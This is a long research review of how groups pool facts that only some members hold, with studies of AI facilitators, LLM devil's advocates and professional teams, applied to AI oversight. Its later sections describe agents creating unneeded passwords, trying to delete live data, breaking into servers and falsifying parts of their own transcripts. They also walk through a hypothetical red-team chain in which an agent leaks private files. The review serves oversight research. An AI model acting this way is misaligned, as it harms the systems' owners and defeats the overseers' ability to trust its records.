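The groups with the fewest and the most agents both reached strong agreement, but on different kinds of description. Groups with few agents kept using people's comparisons, and words such as "rabbit" and "sit" were common. When 75% of the members were agents, the group talked about triangles and squares instead, and people were less satisfied with the result. The agents' descriptions were similar to one another from the start and changed less than people's did, so people's descriptions became more like the agents'.

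This is good evidence that similar AI members can draw a group towards their own way of describing things. Everyone was looking at the same shape, so it isn't evidence about unshared facts. The study also seems to have had only one group for each proportion of agents, so the exact pattern may not replicate. A team with one AI among several people is most like the group with the fewest agents, in which people's own descriptions did best.

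### Deciding before asking the AI

One possible remedy is for people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They would then have to think about what only they know, and could notice if the AI had changed their mind without giving them any new information.

Chen, Gao and Liang had every participant make a paid decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those who then read its reasoning still made less use of the extra rating, so recording a judgement first doesn't remove the problem. It may reduce it, but this can't be determined from the experiment because nobody skipped that step.

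The participants recorded only whether to hire, not their reasons. In a hidden profile, a recorded verdict would usually be wrong, and Faulmüller and colleagues' results suggest that stating it could make people hold on to it. An investigator might do better to write down the facts she has before reading the AI's answer. If the whole team can read the security analyst's note about the extra password, the others can still consider the password after she has decided it doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues' participants worked alone, so the experiment could not test this.

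## Whether a simple procedure would do as well as an AI

Writing down facts before reading an AI's answer takes only pen and paper, and some benefits of AI may be just as easy to get without it. If an AI facilitator helps by structuring the discussion, a chair with a checklist could do the same. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch argue that groups decide better when they discuss and process information more intensively and with less bias, and a chair could in principle bring that about as well as a language model. The exchange-then-decide procedure supports this view, since it made groups of AI agents far more accurate without giving them any new facts.

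The three things that Córdova and colleagues' facilitator did each have a low-tech counterpart. A group can use a grid on the wall in place of the summaries, go round the table in place of the nudges for quiet members, and assign someone to object in place of the devil's-advocate messages.

But many procedures have failed. In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) review several that did not reduce shared-information bias, including holding members accountable for the decision, warning them that their information differs, and telling them to collect all the facts before stating a preference. The one-time message that Alsobay and colleagues tested, which also told people that their information might differ, did not improve decisions either.

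### Who knows what, and whether there is a right answer

People who are warned that they have different information still don't know whom to ask. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, 1995) studies a more specific remedy, giving members roles as experts. Greitemeyer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schittekatte (1996) in which the bias shrank when members knew where to look for unshared facts.

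It seems to matter how many people know who the expert is. In an experiment researchers describe on Social Science Space, groups made a decision about a fictional company, and one member of each group had more information than the rest. Groups discussed unshared facts much more thoroughly when a majority knew who that member was than when half or fewer did. In the invented incident review, the chair should therefore tell everyone that the security analyst has the access logs.

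Greitemeyer and colleagues object that hardly anyone knows before a meeting which facts are shared. But a chair only needs to know who has read which records, a list that usually fits on one page. Córdova and colleagues gave their public AI a similar list, showing which attributes were on each member's sheet, but they didn't give it to the people. Giving the people that list might have brought out some of the same extra facts.

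Another simple remedy is to tell the group that its problem has a right answer. Stasser and Stewart compared groups solving a problem with groups making a judgement, and Greitemeyer and colleagues report that the bias was smaller when the task seemed to have a correct answer. This can't be enough by itself, because Greitemeyer and colleagues told all their own groups that one option was clearly the best, and those groups still solved only 7% of their hidden profiles.

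### Keeping first preferences back

In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) ran four experiments on the effect of learning at the start which option the others favour. In three of them, some participants received made-up information about their colleagues' preferences and others received none. Those who received none were more likely to solve the hidden profile, because they paid more attention to the facts.

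The fourth experiment used real groups that met face to face. According to the British Psychological Society, groups that began by sharing their preferences were again far less successful. Mojzisch told the society that 90% of group discussions start this way, so most teams could try holding back their preferences at first, at no cost.

A rule against early voting could improve a group's decision without changing what its members mention. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt traced the benefit to how closely people attend to what others mention. This is compatible with the finding that telling groups to collect facts before stating preferences doesn't reduce shared-information bias, because that bias is a measure of what people mention.

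### Groups whose members really disagree

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps a group even when every member is wrong. They had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The candidates had the same balance of good and bad points that Zercher and colleagues later used in their AI experiment. The students first studied their information sheets and privately stated a preference. The researchers used those preferences to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Every group had to reach a unanimous decision.

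| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Facts about the best candidate mentioned | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 46% | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody favoured the best | 46 | 58% | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best | 42 | 77% | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | – | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of all the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed chose a candidate without mentioning any facts.

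The rise from 7% to 26% is barely statistically significant, so the true benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong could be anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 30. The further rise to 62% is much clearer, but the researchers couldn't assign students to favour the best candidate. Those who did so despite a misleading sheet may have differed from the others in ways that also helped their groups.

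In Zercher and colleagues' study, which used almost the same task, teams chose correctly 68% of the time when an AI had every fact. Groups with one member who already favoured the best candidate did nearly as well with no AI and no notes. An organisation can't identify such a person without knowing the answer, but it can select people who disagree. If there are only two options, as in the invented review, any disagreement means someone favours the right one.

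Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in 1985, probably because their experiment produced little disagreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a later calculation that at most 15 of the 1985 groups had the intended mix of preferences.

If each of the four investigators in the invented review had studied their own evidence and formed a view before reading the common briefing, some might have begun the discussion favouring model misbehaviour as the explanation. This would be a simple way to create real disagreement, but none of these experiments tested it.

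### Assigned advocates

A team that already agrees can assign someone to argue the other side. Greitemeyer and colleagues tested a version in which everyone took turns. Each of the three members argued for a different option for three minutes, whatever they really thought, and then they swapped until everyone had argued for all three. They then had four minutes to discuss freely and decide. Fourteen groups used this procedure and 14 talked freely throughout. Each group did four tasks, such as choosing a flat or a site for a sports shop, three of which were hidden profiles.

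| | Free discussion | Rotating advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts mentioned | 69% | 76% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 38% | 44% |

The groups with advocates got better with practice, covering 37% of unshared facts in the first task and 49% in the fourth. But their decisions were not clearly better. No group of either kind reached the right answer unless at least one member had favoured it at the start. With only 28 groups, the experiment had about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit.

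Greitemeyer and colleagues think that the groups exchanged enough information but discounted it. The averages suggest that they also mentioned too little. In the hidden profiles, the right option had nine good points, all unshared, and three bad ones, all shared. The misleading favourite had six good points, all shared, and six bad ones, all unshared. If a group mentions a proportion *s* of the shared facts and *u* of the unshared ones, the right option leads by

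(9*u* − 3*s*) − (6*s* − 6*u*) = 15*u* − 9*s*.

With advocates, that comes to 15 × 0.44 − 9 × 0.76, or about −0.2, and without them it is about −0.5. These figures are rough because the percentages also cover the fourth task, but the typical group seems to have heard about as much in favour of the wrong option as the right one. The advocates brought out more facts, but not enough to show which option was better.

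### Why an assigned critic may not replace a real one

A group must persuade a real dissenter before it can decide unanimously, but an assigned advocate can drop the argument as soon as the exercise ends. In 76% of Greitemeyer and colleagues' hidden-profile discussions, all three members had started out favouring the same wrong option, so nobody was left to persuade once their turns as advocates were over. Advocacy was therefore tested mostly on the hardest kind of group, and it might work better where members are already divided.

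People assigned to disagree may argue less convincingly for something they don't believe, and their colleagues may discount an argument they know is part of a role. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that the role can make colleagues less accepting of the person who plays it. One reason to give the role to an AI is that it doesn't have to worry about its standing in the team. It wouldn't necessarily be more convincing, because everyone would still know it had been told to disagree.

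Devil's advocates did better in earlier studies, but Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that all group members in those studies had the same information. An advocate can help people think harder about facts they already have without helping them learn what their colleagues know.

### A language model as devil's advocate

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) also gave everyone the same information. Their 120 online groups, most with three members, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A prediction program called RiskComp gave each group a recommendation. The researchers had deliberately trained it on a skewed sample, so it was often wrong about Black defendants with few earlier offences.

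Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 played that role, challenging either RiskComp's recommendation or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. The version that replied throughout answered only messages it classified as both analysing the case and supporting the position under challenge.

Of the four versions, only the one that argued with RiskComp throughout the discussion clearly raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points, which is about half a decision over the eight defendants each group judged. The result was only just statistically significant, and with four versions to compare, one could reach significance by chance. The gain also came mainly on the kinds of defendants represented in RiskComp's training data, not on those where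 it was least reliable.

Challenging the majority had no clear effect. Only 17 groups had the version that challenged the majority throughout the discussion, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the other benefit. The more promising use for an oversight team may be to have one model question another's recommendation before the panel accepts it.

People in the most accurate groups thought they had done worst. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant arguing made people uncomfortable.

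The usefulness of the AI's questions also depends on the task. In the chat records, the AI sometimes asked about facts that were not in the defendant's profile, which annoyed people because nobody had them. In a hidden-profile task, a colleague might have the missing fact, so the same question could be the most useful one in the meeting.

The later experiment by Córdova and colleagues did use a hidden profile. Most participants with an AI saw at least one devil's-advocate message, but the experiment didn't test those messages separately.

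### What meeting software already showed

Researchers had a similar hope for meeting software in the 1990s. If people could type at the same time, without waiting for a turn or worrying about their status, they might share more. Dennis found that they did share more information this way but didn't use it well.

*A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* (Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues, 2011) combined 94 studies of 5,596 groups that met in person or communicated through technology. Teams that relied on slower, text-based tools such as email and shared databases shared more of the facts that only some members knew than teams that met face to face, with a correlation of .43 across six studies. Tools closer to live conversation, such as video calls and instant messaging, made no clear difference. Averaged over both kinds of tool, the advantage was small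 and uncertain, which fits the earlier finding by Lu and colleagues that groups communicating by computer do about as well as groups meeting in person.

The extra facts may be worth less to such teams, however.

| Correlation with team performance | Face-to-face teams | Virtual teams |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out unshared facts | .43 | .33 |
| Sharing information openly, whoever already had it | .28 | .46 |

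Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that open conversation builds the trust that virtual teams otherwise lack. If so, a system that reduces a discussion to new facts could remove the conversation that helps people believe them. The evidence for this is limited, because only four studies measured unshared facts and performance in virtual teams.

A form that people fill in before a meeting might therefore bring out many unshared facts without any AI. In the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues and by Córdova and colleagues, all the groups talked by text chat, with or without a facilitator. An AI that joined a spoken meeting and asked people to type their facts might get credit for a benefit that came from the typing.

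### What an AI can do that a written procedure can't

A written procedure can't detect that someone has gone silent, but this matters less if the chair asks each person to speak in turn. Everyone then contributes, though what they say may not be new.

Nudges may not explain Córdova and colleagues' result. About three in five people with the public AI received a nudge, compared with one in four with the private AI, yet both versions led to the same number of correct decisions.

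Timing is harder to write into a procedure. A procedure can forbid a vote in the first 20 minutes, but it can't detect that everyone has quietly settled on an answer after five. A good chair can notice this, but in a hidden profile the chair probably favours the same wrong option and so sees no reason to interrupt. An AI facilitator without any facts doesn't start with that preference. However, Liu and colleagues' comparison of facilitators gave no sign that better timing improves decisions.

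The written alternative looks strongest as a replacement for an AI's summaries. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* reports that individuals working on hidden profiles were more likely to identify the best and worst options if they listed and organised all the information. Few other remedies have improved how people use facts they have already received. In Córdova and colleagues' task, three people could have filled in a grid of ten attributes for three candidates in a few minutes, and an empty square would have shown them what to ask about. An AI could help more in an incident review, which has no ready-made list of attributes, by sorting what people say into a list while they keep talking.

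An AI may also be better at making sure that a team follows a procedure. In the experiments, a researcher timed the advocates' turns and collected private preferences. At work, a busy team may skip both steps. An AI could run the procedure every time, including for a panel with no trained chair.

None of these experiments compared an AI facilitator with a well-designed written procedure on the same hidden profile. Alsobay and colleagues came closest, but their one-time message only encouraged people to share information, and their human facilitators were untrained. The experiments also didn't compare an AI devil's advocate with a real dissenter, or test the exchange-then-decide procedure on people.

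A useful experiment would repeat Córdova and colleagues' hiring task with four kinds of group: those with no help, those with a grid and a rule against stating early preferences, those with the AI, and those with an AI that runs the grid and enforces the rule. It would need to be much larger than the original. If the grid led to 45% correct decisions and the AI to 57%, researchers would need about 290 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Córdova and colleagues had 46.

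## Evidence from trained and professional teams

Most experiments on pooling put students or online strangers together for half an hour or less. Hidden-profile studies of medical teams suggest that training and fixed roles aren't enough to ensure pooling, although training could help a doctor recognise that an odd symptom matters and roles could tell people whom to ask. Long-standing colleagues might also pool more than strangers do, because they may know what each of them tends to notice. Studies of trained teams working with AI are harder to interpret because hardly any tracked facts that only one person had.

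### Training and rank without an AI

In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave three-person medical teams two hypothetical cases to diagnose. They gave some facts about each patient to all three members and divided the rest among them. The teams were more likely to mention the shared facts, and to mention them earlier. Diagnoses were more accurate when teams pooled more unshared facts, but not when they pooled more shared ones. In an earlier study with the same main title (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1996), shared facts also came up more often and sooner.

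In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (2000), Christensen, Larson and colleagues tested hidden profiles more directly. Each of their 24 teams had a resident (a doctor training in a specialty), an intern in the first year after medical school and a third-year medical student. Each member watched a different version of a filmed interview with an actor playing the patient, rather than reading a list of facts, so members had to notice the facts as well as remember them. Half of the cases were hidden profiles, in which the correct diagnosis depended on facts that appeared in only one version. The teams mentioned shared facts significantly more often than unshared ones, and they misdiagnosed the hidden-profile cases significantly more often than the others.

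The teams in the 1998 study were junior, made up of 48 interns and 24 students, according to *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review by Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019). Senior doctors might do better, although Radcliffe and colleagues report that experience made no significant difference to accuracy in the study by Christensen and colleagues. The review covers 15 studies of medical decisions that draw on several people. None of them followed what happened to patients as a result, so the harm that unshared facts cause in real hospitals is unknown.

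In the 1998 study, team leaders asked more questions and repeated shared facts more often than other members. As the discussion went on, they also became more likely than others to repeat unshared facts. But repetition didn't make the diagnoses more accurate, so a leader may help more by getting a fact mentioned than by repeating it.

Radcliffe and colleagues also say the 1998 study showed that teams diagnose better when someone instructs them to share information. In their own summary, Larson and colleagues attribute the better diagnoses to the pooling of unshared facts and don't mention the instruction. Similar instructions did little in the student experiments, so Radcliffe and colleagues' account is weak support for simply telling a professional team to share.

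### Asking a machine for facts

Fixed roles should help most when everyone knows who has which facts. This is easy to arrange when one team member is a machine with its own job, as in one simulation of intensive care and another of drone flying.

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a simulated life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator called Autovent, which adjusted the patient's breathing support automatically. The team could get information from it only if someone opened its screens and looked for patterns in the data. The participants had used Autovent for almost three years on average, but no two of them had worked in the same team before.

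The researchers coded 9,850 events from video and looked at what happened directly after someone consulted the ventilator or asked a colleague for information. The table gives *z*-values, which compare how often one event followed another with how often it would in a random order. Values above 1.96 mean it followed clearly more often than chance, and values below −1.96 clearly less often.

| What happened | Better-performing teams | Worse-performing teams |
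|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator, then suggested a new diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulted the ventilator, then voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then suggested a new diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asked a colleague, then voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The better teams consulted the ventilator about 16 times per 20 minutes, compared with 19 times in the other teams, a difference that could be chance. The teams differed more in what they did after consulting it, especially in voicing doubts. The gap between 3.01 and 1.55 is too small to show that the two kinds of team differ in how they reach new diagnoses.

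Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when they can point to a machine. Anyone at the bedside can also check a screen, unlike a nurse's memory of something seen an hour earlier. If being able to check the evidence matters, an investigator may find it easier to raise the extra password by opening the log at the right line than by only describing it. Bienefeld and colleagues also warn that people who "hide behind the technology" might stop raising equally valid doubts of their own.

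The study can't establish that consulting the ventilator caused any of this, because skilled teams may read its data better. The negative values for asking colleagues may also be weak evidence about people as sources, since a question such as whether the patient's heart rate was already low probably leads to more questions before anyone contradicts anyone. More importantly for pooling, the researchers didn't record which facts each clinician had, and the teams could reach the diagnosis without the ventilator's information. The researchers measured speaking up, which is close to the first step of pooling but not identical to it.

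McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, studied an AI that could send messages as well as answer them. Teams of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator had the route and its speed and altitude limits, the photographer knew what the camera needed, and the pilot had to fly in a way that suited both. The pilot was the AI in ten teams, an inexperienced person in another ten, and in the last ten an experimenter who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moment.

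*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), the project's technical report, gives the average scores. Teams started each mission with 1,000 points and lost some for mistakes and delays.

| Pilot | Team's score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 293 | 608 | 820 |
| Inexperienced person | 249 | 765 | 866 |
| Experimenter | 398 | 854 | 939 |

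Teams with the program did slightly better than teams with an inexperienced pilot, but the difference could be chance, and the teams with the program were less efficient at the targets. They also asked for information more than they offered it, while the all-human teams did the opposite. In a companion experiment with only human pilots, Cooke and colleagues found that teams asked less and offered more with practice. Teammates therefore seem able to learn within a day to offer facts unasked. The teams with the program got worse between the first mission and the fifth, although technical faults may be part of the reason, since the program stopped responding in four missions.

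The experimenter's teams did best, which fits the idea that a simple routine for asking for information can help a lot. But the experimenter also flew better than the other pilots, so not all of the gain came from sharing information.

The participants were students, not professional drone crews. Their task required them to pass on facts that only one member had, so it was closer to pooling than the task in the intensive-care study. However, everyone knew in advance what kind of information the others needed, and no shared facts pointed to a wrong answer. The security analyst in the invented incident review has a harder job, because nobody has told her that the investigation needs information about passwords.

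The pilot program is also very old for an AI system. It ran on ACT-R, a model of human thinking built from hand-written rules, and its English was so limited that its teammates had to follow a template when writing to it. A current language model would understand them easily but might not volunteer more information, since the language models in HiddenBench also left out facts that only they had. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, a 2026 article, still advises training clinicians to ask an AI for information that only it has, because that information may otherwise never come up.

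### General expertise and what a colleague saw

The largest experiment with professionals took place at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) first reported results for 776 employees in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. The journal version, published in June 2026, analyses 791, of whom 776 completed every survey. Between May and July 2024, the researchers randomly assigned employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day online developing an idea for a real problem in their own part of the business.

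Experts who didn't know how anyone had worked then rated the proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. The gap between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance.

The experts also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, research staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either technical or commercial, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues take as a sign that one partner had dominated. With AI, more of the pairs' proposals fell in between. The evidence for domination is thin, though. On the measure the researchers used, a completely even spread scores about 0.56 and two separate clusters score higher, but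 the proposals from pairs without AI scored only 0.564.

The proposals may have become more balanced because the same AI wrote much of them, rather than because it helped the two departments share what they knew. In many of the proposals, the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, but they didn't report which facts only one partner had or whether that partner mentioned them. Their results therefore show a possible effect of pooling, but not whether pooling occurred.

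An AI like this one supplies general expertise, the kind of knowledge that many people have and have written down. It can tell a marketing manager how absorbent materials usually work, but not that a colleague saw a trial batch leak yesterday, unless someone has told it. Hospital teams have a similar division of knowledge. In *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds*, an intern explained that junior doctors often know more about what is happening with the patient, while consultants bring understanding and experience. A language model could supply some of the consultant's knowledge, but not what the junior doctor learned at the bedside that morning.

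General expertise can still make an unshared fact more useful, but somebody who knows the fact has to mention it. In the invented incident review, suppose again that each fact doubles the odds of the explanation it favours, so every investigator arrives at 4 to 1 for operator error. An AI with no access to the case then explains that an agent creating a password it doesn't need is a serious warning sign, which should change the odds by a factor of eight instead of two. The security analyst, who knows about the password, moves from 4 to 1 to even odds. The other three stay at 4 to 1 because they don't know about it. If she tells them, each of them moves to 2 to 1 for model misbehaviour.

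Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that companies may want to reconsider team size, since one person with AI did as well as two people without it. That may be sensible for early product ideas, where general knowledge is very useful. But if the company in the invented review replaced its test lead with an AI that knew a great deal about testing, it would lose knowledge of the trial in which the agent also tried to delete live data. The remaining facts would be tied at three each, and the team could not recover the missing one through discussion.

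The experiment also gives reason for caution about how well teams with AI judge options, and judging is most of what an oversight team does. Participants came up with five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people who had AI, whether alone or in pairs, and 20% for guessing. The difference between the groups with and without AI is barely statistically significant, and people with AI may not have used it to make the choice. They still ended up with better ideas because they had better ones to choose from. A review panel usually can't count on that advantage, because it has to judge whatever system or incident it receives.

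### Teams with a shared history

The pairs at Procter & Gamble had long careers at the company, but most hadn't worked together before. Nor had the clinicians in the intensive-care study. Colleagues with a shared history may have a better idea of who knows what, which psychologists call a transactive memory system. *From stable teamwork to dynamic teaming in the ambulatory care diagnostic process* describes how teams can lose this knowledge when their members change. If another hospital treated a patient's prostate cancer years ago and recent notes don't mention it, the current doctors may not know to ask about it.

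In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) ran an experiment with 41 final-year students in eight existing teams, which had formed at the start of the academic year. Four teams could use ChatGPT-4o mini while they dealt with 18 simulated emergencies, and four could not.

The teams without AI gave the right answer 93% of the time, compared with 83% for the teams with it. With so few teams, this difference could be chance. Instructors rated all four teams without AI at 5 out of 5 for teamwork, and the teams with AI at 3, 3, 4 and 5. The instructors noticed that students with AI often turned to the laptop or read its answers in silence instead of talking the case through. They could see which teams had the laptop, which may have influenced their ratings. The students used a small model, wrote to it in Finnish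 and got vague replies, so a better model might have been less of a distraction.

Everyone on a team saw the same case, so Gustafsson and colleagues didn't measure whether teams pool unshared facts. But silent reading would be a bigger problem in a hidden profile, where members have to talk to share the facts only they hold. These students talked less even though they had known one another for months.

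Human and AI teams with a long history together remain largely unstudied. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found little research on how such teams form an identity or improve over the long term. A panel that works with the same AI for a year might learn what to ask it and when to doubt it, but it might also come to assume that the AI would have mentioned anything important.

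## Review panels, red teams and incident investigations

The people in the hidden-profile experiments with AI chose cities, professors or pilots. None judged a real AI system or explained a real accident, so what the results mean for an oversight team depends on how closely it resembles one of the groups tested, above all in who has which facts. The table describes typical teams, though companies divide the work in different ways.

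| Team | Facts that often only one member has | Closest tested arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Review panel | Developers know what went wrong in training, testers know their own results, and sales staff know who will use the system | Hiring groups with an AI facilitator |
| Red team | Each tester knows which of their attacks worked and which failed | AI agents that exchange facts before they decide |
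| Incident investigation | Log analysts know what the system did, witnesses know what they saw and intended, and specialists know what is normal | Pilot-selection teams whose AI had a full or partial record |

In all three kinds of team, the AI assistant may be related to the system under review, which could make it a poor judge of that system.

### Review panels

A panel deciding whether an AI system is fit for release looks a lot like the hiring groups that Córdova and colleagues studied. Each member has looked into different attributes, and a facilitator could summarise, encourage quiet members to speak and object to quick agreement without knowing any test results. But the hiring groups had an agreed rule for choosing the best candidate. A panel has no formula for how many good test results make up for one weak safeguard, so a summary would help it less in reaching a decision.

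Panels also tend to work with scores, which can hide the facts behind them. Suppose a company relies on three safeguards to stop criminals from using its model to write malware: a filter on requests, software that flags suspicious accounts, and an identity check. Harm follows only if all three fail. Everyone on the panel starts out believing that each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, which puts the risk at

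0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Three reviewers then test one safeguard each, and each finds that hers doesn't work. Each reviewer still trusts the two she didn't test, so she puts the risk at 1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

If the reviewers exchange their reasons, they learn that nothing stands in the criminals' way, but if they exchange only their estimates, they see three people who agree on 1%. The panel can correct for what the reviewers had in common by multiplying their three odds and dividing by the square of the starting odds, but this raises the estimate to only about 51%. The correction falls short because, as with the two connectors, the facts matter only in combination. A careful chair might still notice that all three estimates are ten times the starting figure and ask why.

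Matching verdicts can also conceal a disagreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in 2026. It agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A panel that collected only risk ratings would have recorded two votes for "low" and missed the disagreement about the threshold, which was the point most worth discussing.

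If the panel gives an AI all its files, the arrangement looks more like the pilot experiment by Zercher and colleagues, in which an AI that had every fact greatly improved decisions. But the files contain only what somebody wrote down. Human reviewers face the same limit when a company gives them a finished document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such reviewers can find weak arguments and contradictions, but they can't easily find a test that the company ran and left out.

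The easiest way an AI could help a panel is by asking each member for the facts behind their score before showing anyone the others' scores. A form could do this too, but an AI could also ask follow-up questions. For example, it could ask the reviewer who tested the filter what she is assuming about the identity check.

### Red teams

A red team searches for failures rather than choosing from a list of options, and nobody can give it a complete set of facts because nobody knows how many failures there are. Anthropic made a similar point when it and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing such tests involves so many choices that no single research team can explore all the useful ones, and that testers do better when organisations share what they learn.

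Companies deliberately divide the work among different teams. OpenAI says it asks outside teams to apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams assessed, among other things, how well the model could work on its own for long periods, whether it would scheme or deceive, and how useful it would be for cyberattacks. This covers more than having every team run the same tests, but most findings are at first known only to the team that made them.

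Pooling those findings matters partly because failures can combine. Suppose one tester discovers a wording that makes an agent list the names of private files, and another discovers that the agent will email any file to anyone who gives its exact name. The first tester might rate their finding as minor because file names reveal little, and the second might do the same because a stranger wouldn't know the names. But a stranger could use the first failure to get the names and the second to get every file.

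Testers can also use each other's findings to estimate how many failures remain. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose Ana finds 20 failures, Ben finds 15, and five of them are the same. Ben has found a quarter of Ana's failures. If he finds about a quarter of all failures, his 15 imply a total of 60:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60.

Suppose two red team members search a system independently, and every failure is equally easy to find. One finds 20 failures and the other finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second member found a quarter of the first member's failures, so the second member's 15 are probably about a quarter of all the failures, which puts the total at about 60. Together they have found 30 different failures, so about 30 remain. If they tell each other only how many they found, they can't make this estimate, because they don't know how many failures are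 on both lists. They could have found anywhere from 20 to 35 different failures.

Sharing an AI assistant could make the estimate too low. Suppose Ana and Ben ask the same model for ideas and, as a result, ten of the failures they find are the same. The estimated total falls to (20 × 15) / 10 = 30. They have found 25 different failures, so only five seem to remain, although the system is no safer than before. The method assumes that testers search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Even without AI, testers tend to find the same easy failures, which lowers the estimate, so a team should treat the result as a minimum.

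The exchange-then-decide procedure that worked for AI agents would be simple to adapt: each tester would list the failures they found and the attacks that didn't work before anyone rated how serious the failures were. In HiddenBench, though, each agent had only about one unshared fact. A tester may have hundreds, most of them trivial, and has to choose which to mention without knowing what would matter to a colleague. An AI that read everyone's notes could look for pairs like the file names and the emails, but it would probably also suggest many pairs that don't work, and people would have to test them.

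Some findings will be wrong, since a failure that one tester saw once may have been a fluke. Imel and colleagues showed that giving special weight to the rarest facts backfires when those facts are misleading. The natural check is for someone else to repeat the attack. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it.

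Two testers may get different results from the same model if they run it inside different software. If one can't reproduce a failure the other found, the team might discard a real problem, much as groups give less credit to facts that nobody else can confirm. An AI could reduce this risk by recording the exact set-up with each finding.

An evaluator that works with several companies can learn things about each one that the others don't know. In the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An evaluator with this access might see the same failure in two companies' models, but confidentiality could prevent it from telling either company about the other.

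### Incident investigations

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning* opens with a scenario close to an incident investigation. Li, Naito and Shirado imagine a team of AI agents diagnosing a system failure. One agent monitors network logs, another hardware sensors and a third software errors, and none can find the cause alone. A real investigation also needs people, because logs don't record what an operator meant by an instruction or why an engineer thought a warning was normal.

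The best-documented recent case is the inquiry into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were extremely long, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They estimate that this analysis and their other experiments used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

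The record these AI agents had differed in every respect from the full record the AI had in the pilot experiment, although the agents and that AI seem similar at first.

| | Pilot experiment | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 facts | About 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Completeness | Every fact | A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing |
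| Accuracy | All true | Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated |

An investigation that relies on AI to read a large set of transcripts may be good at finding common patterns and poor at finding the one transcript that explains how the incident began. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of noticing a certain kind of event in each transcript that contains one. If ten transcripts contain such an event, the AI will notice at least one with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, but if only one does, the chance is 50%. Human groups miss facts that only one member knows for the same reason, since those facts have fewer chances to come up.

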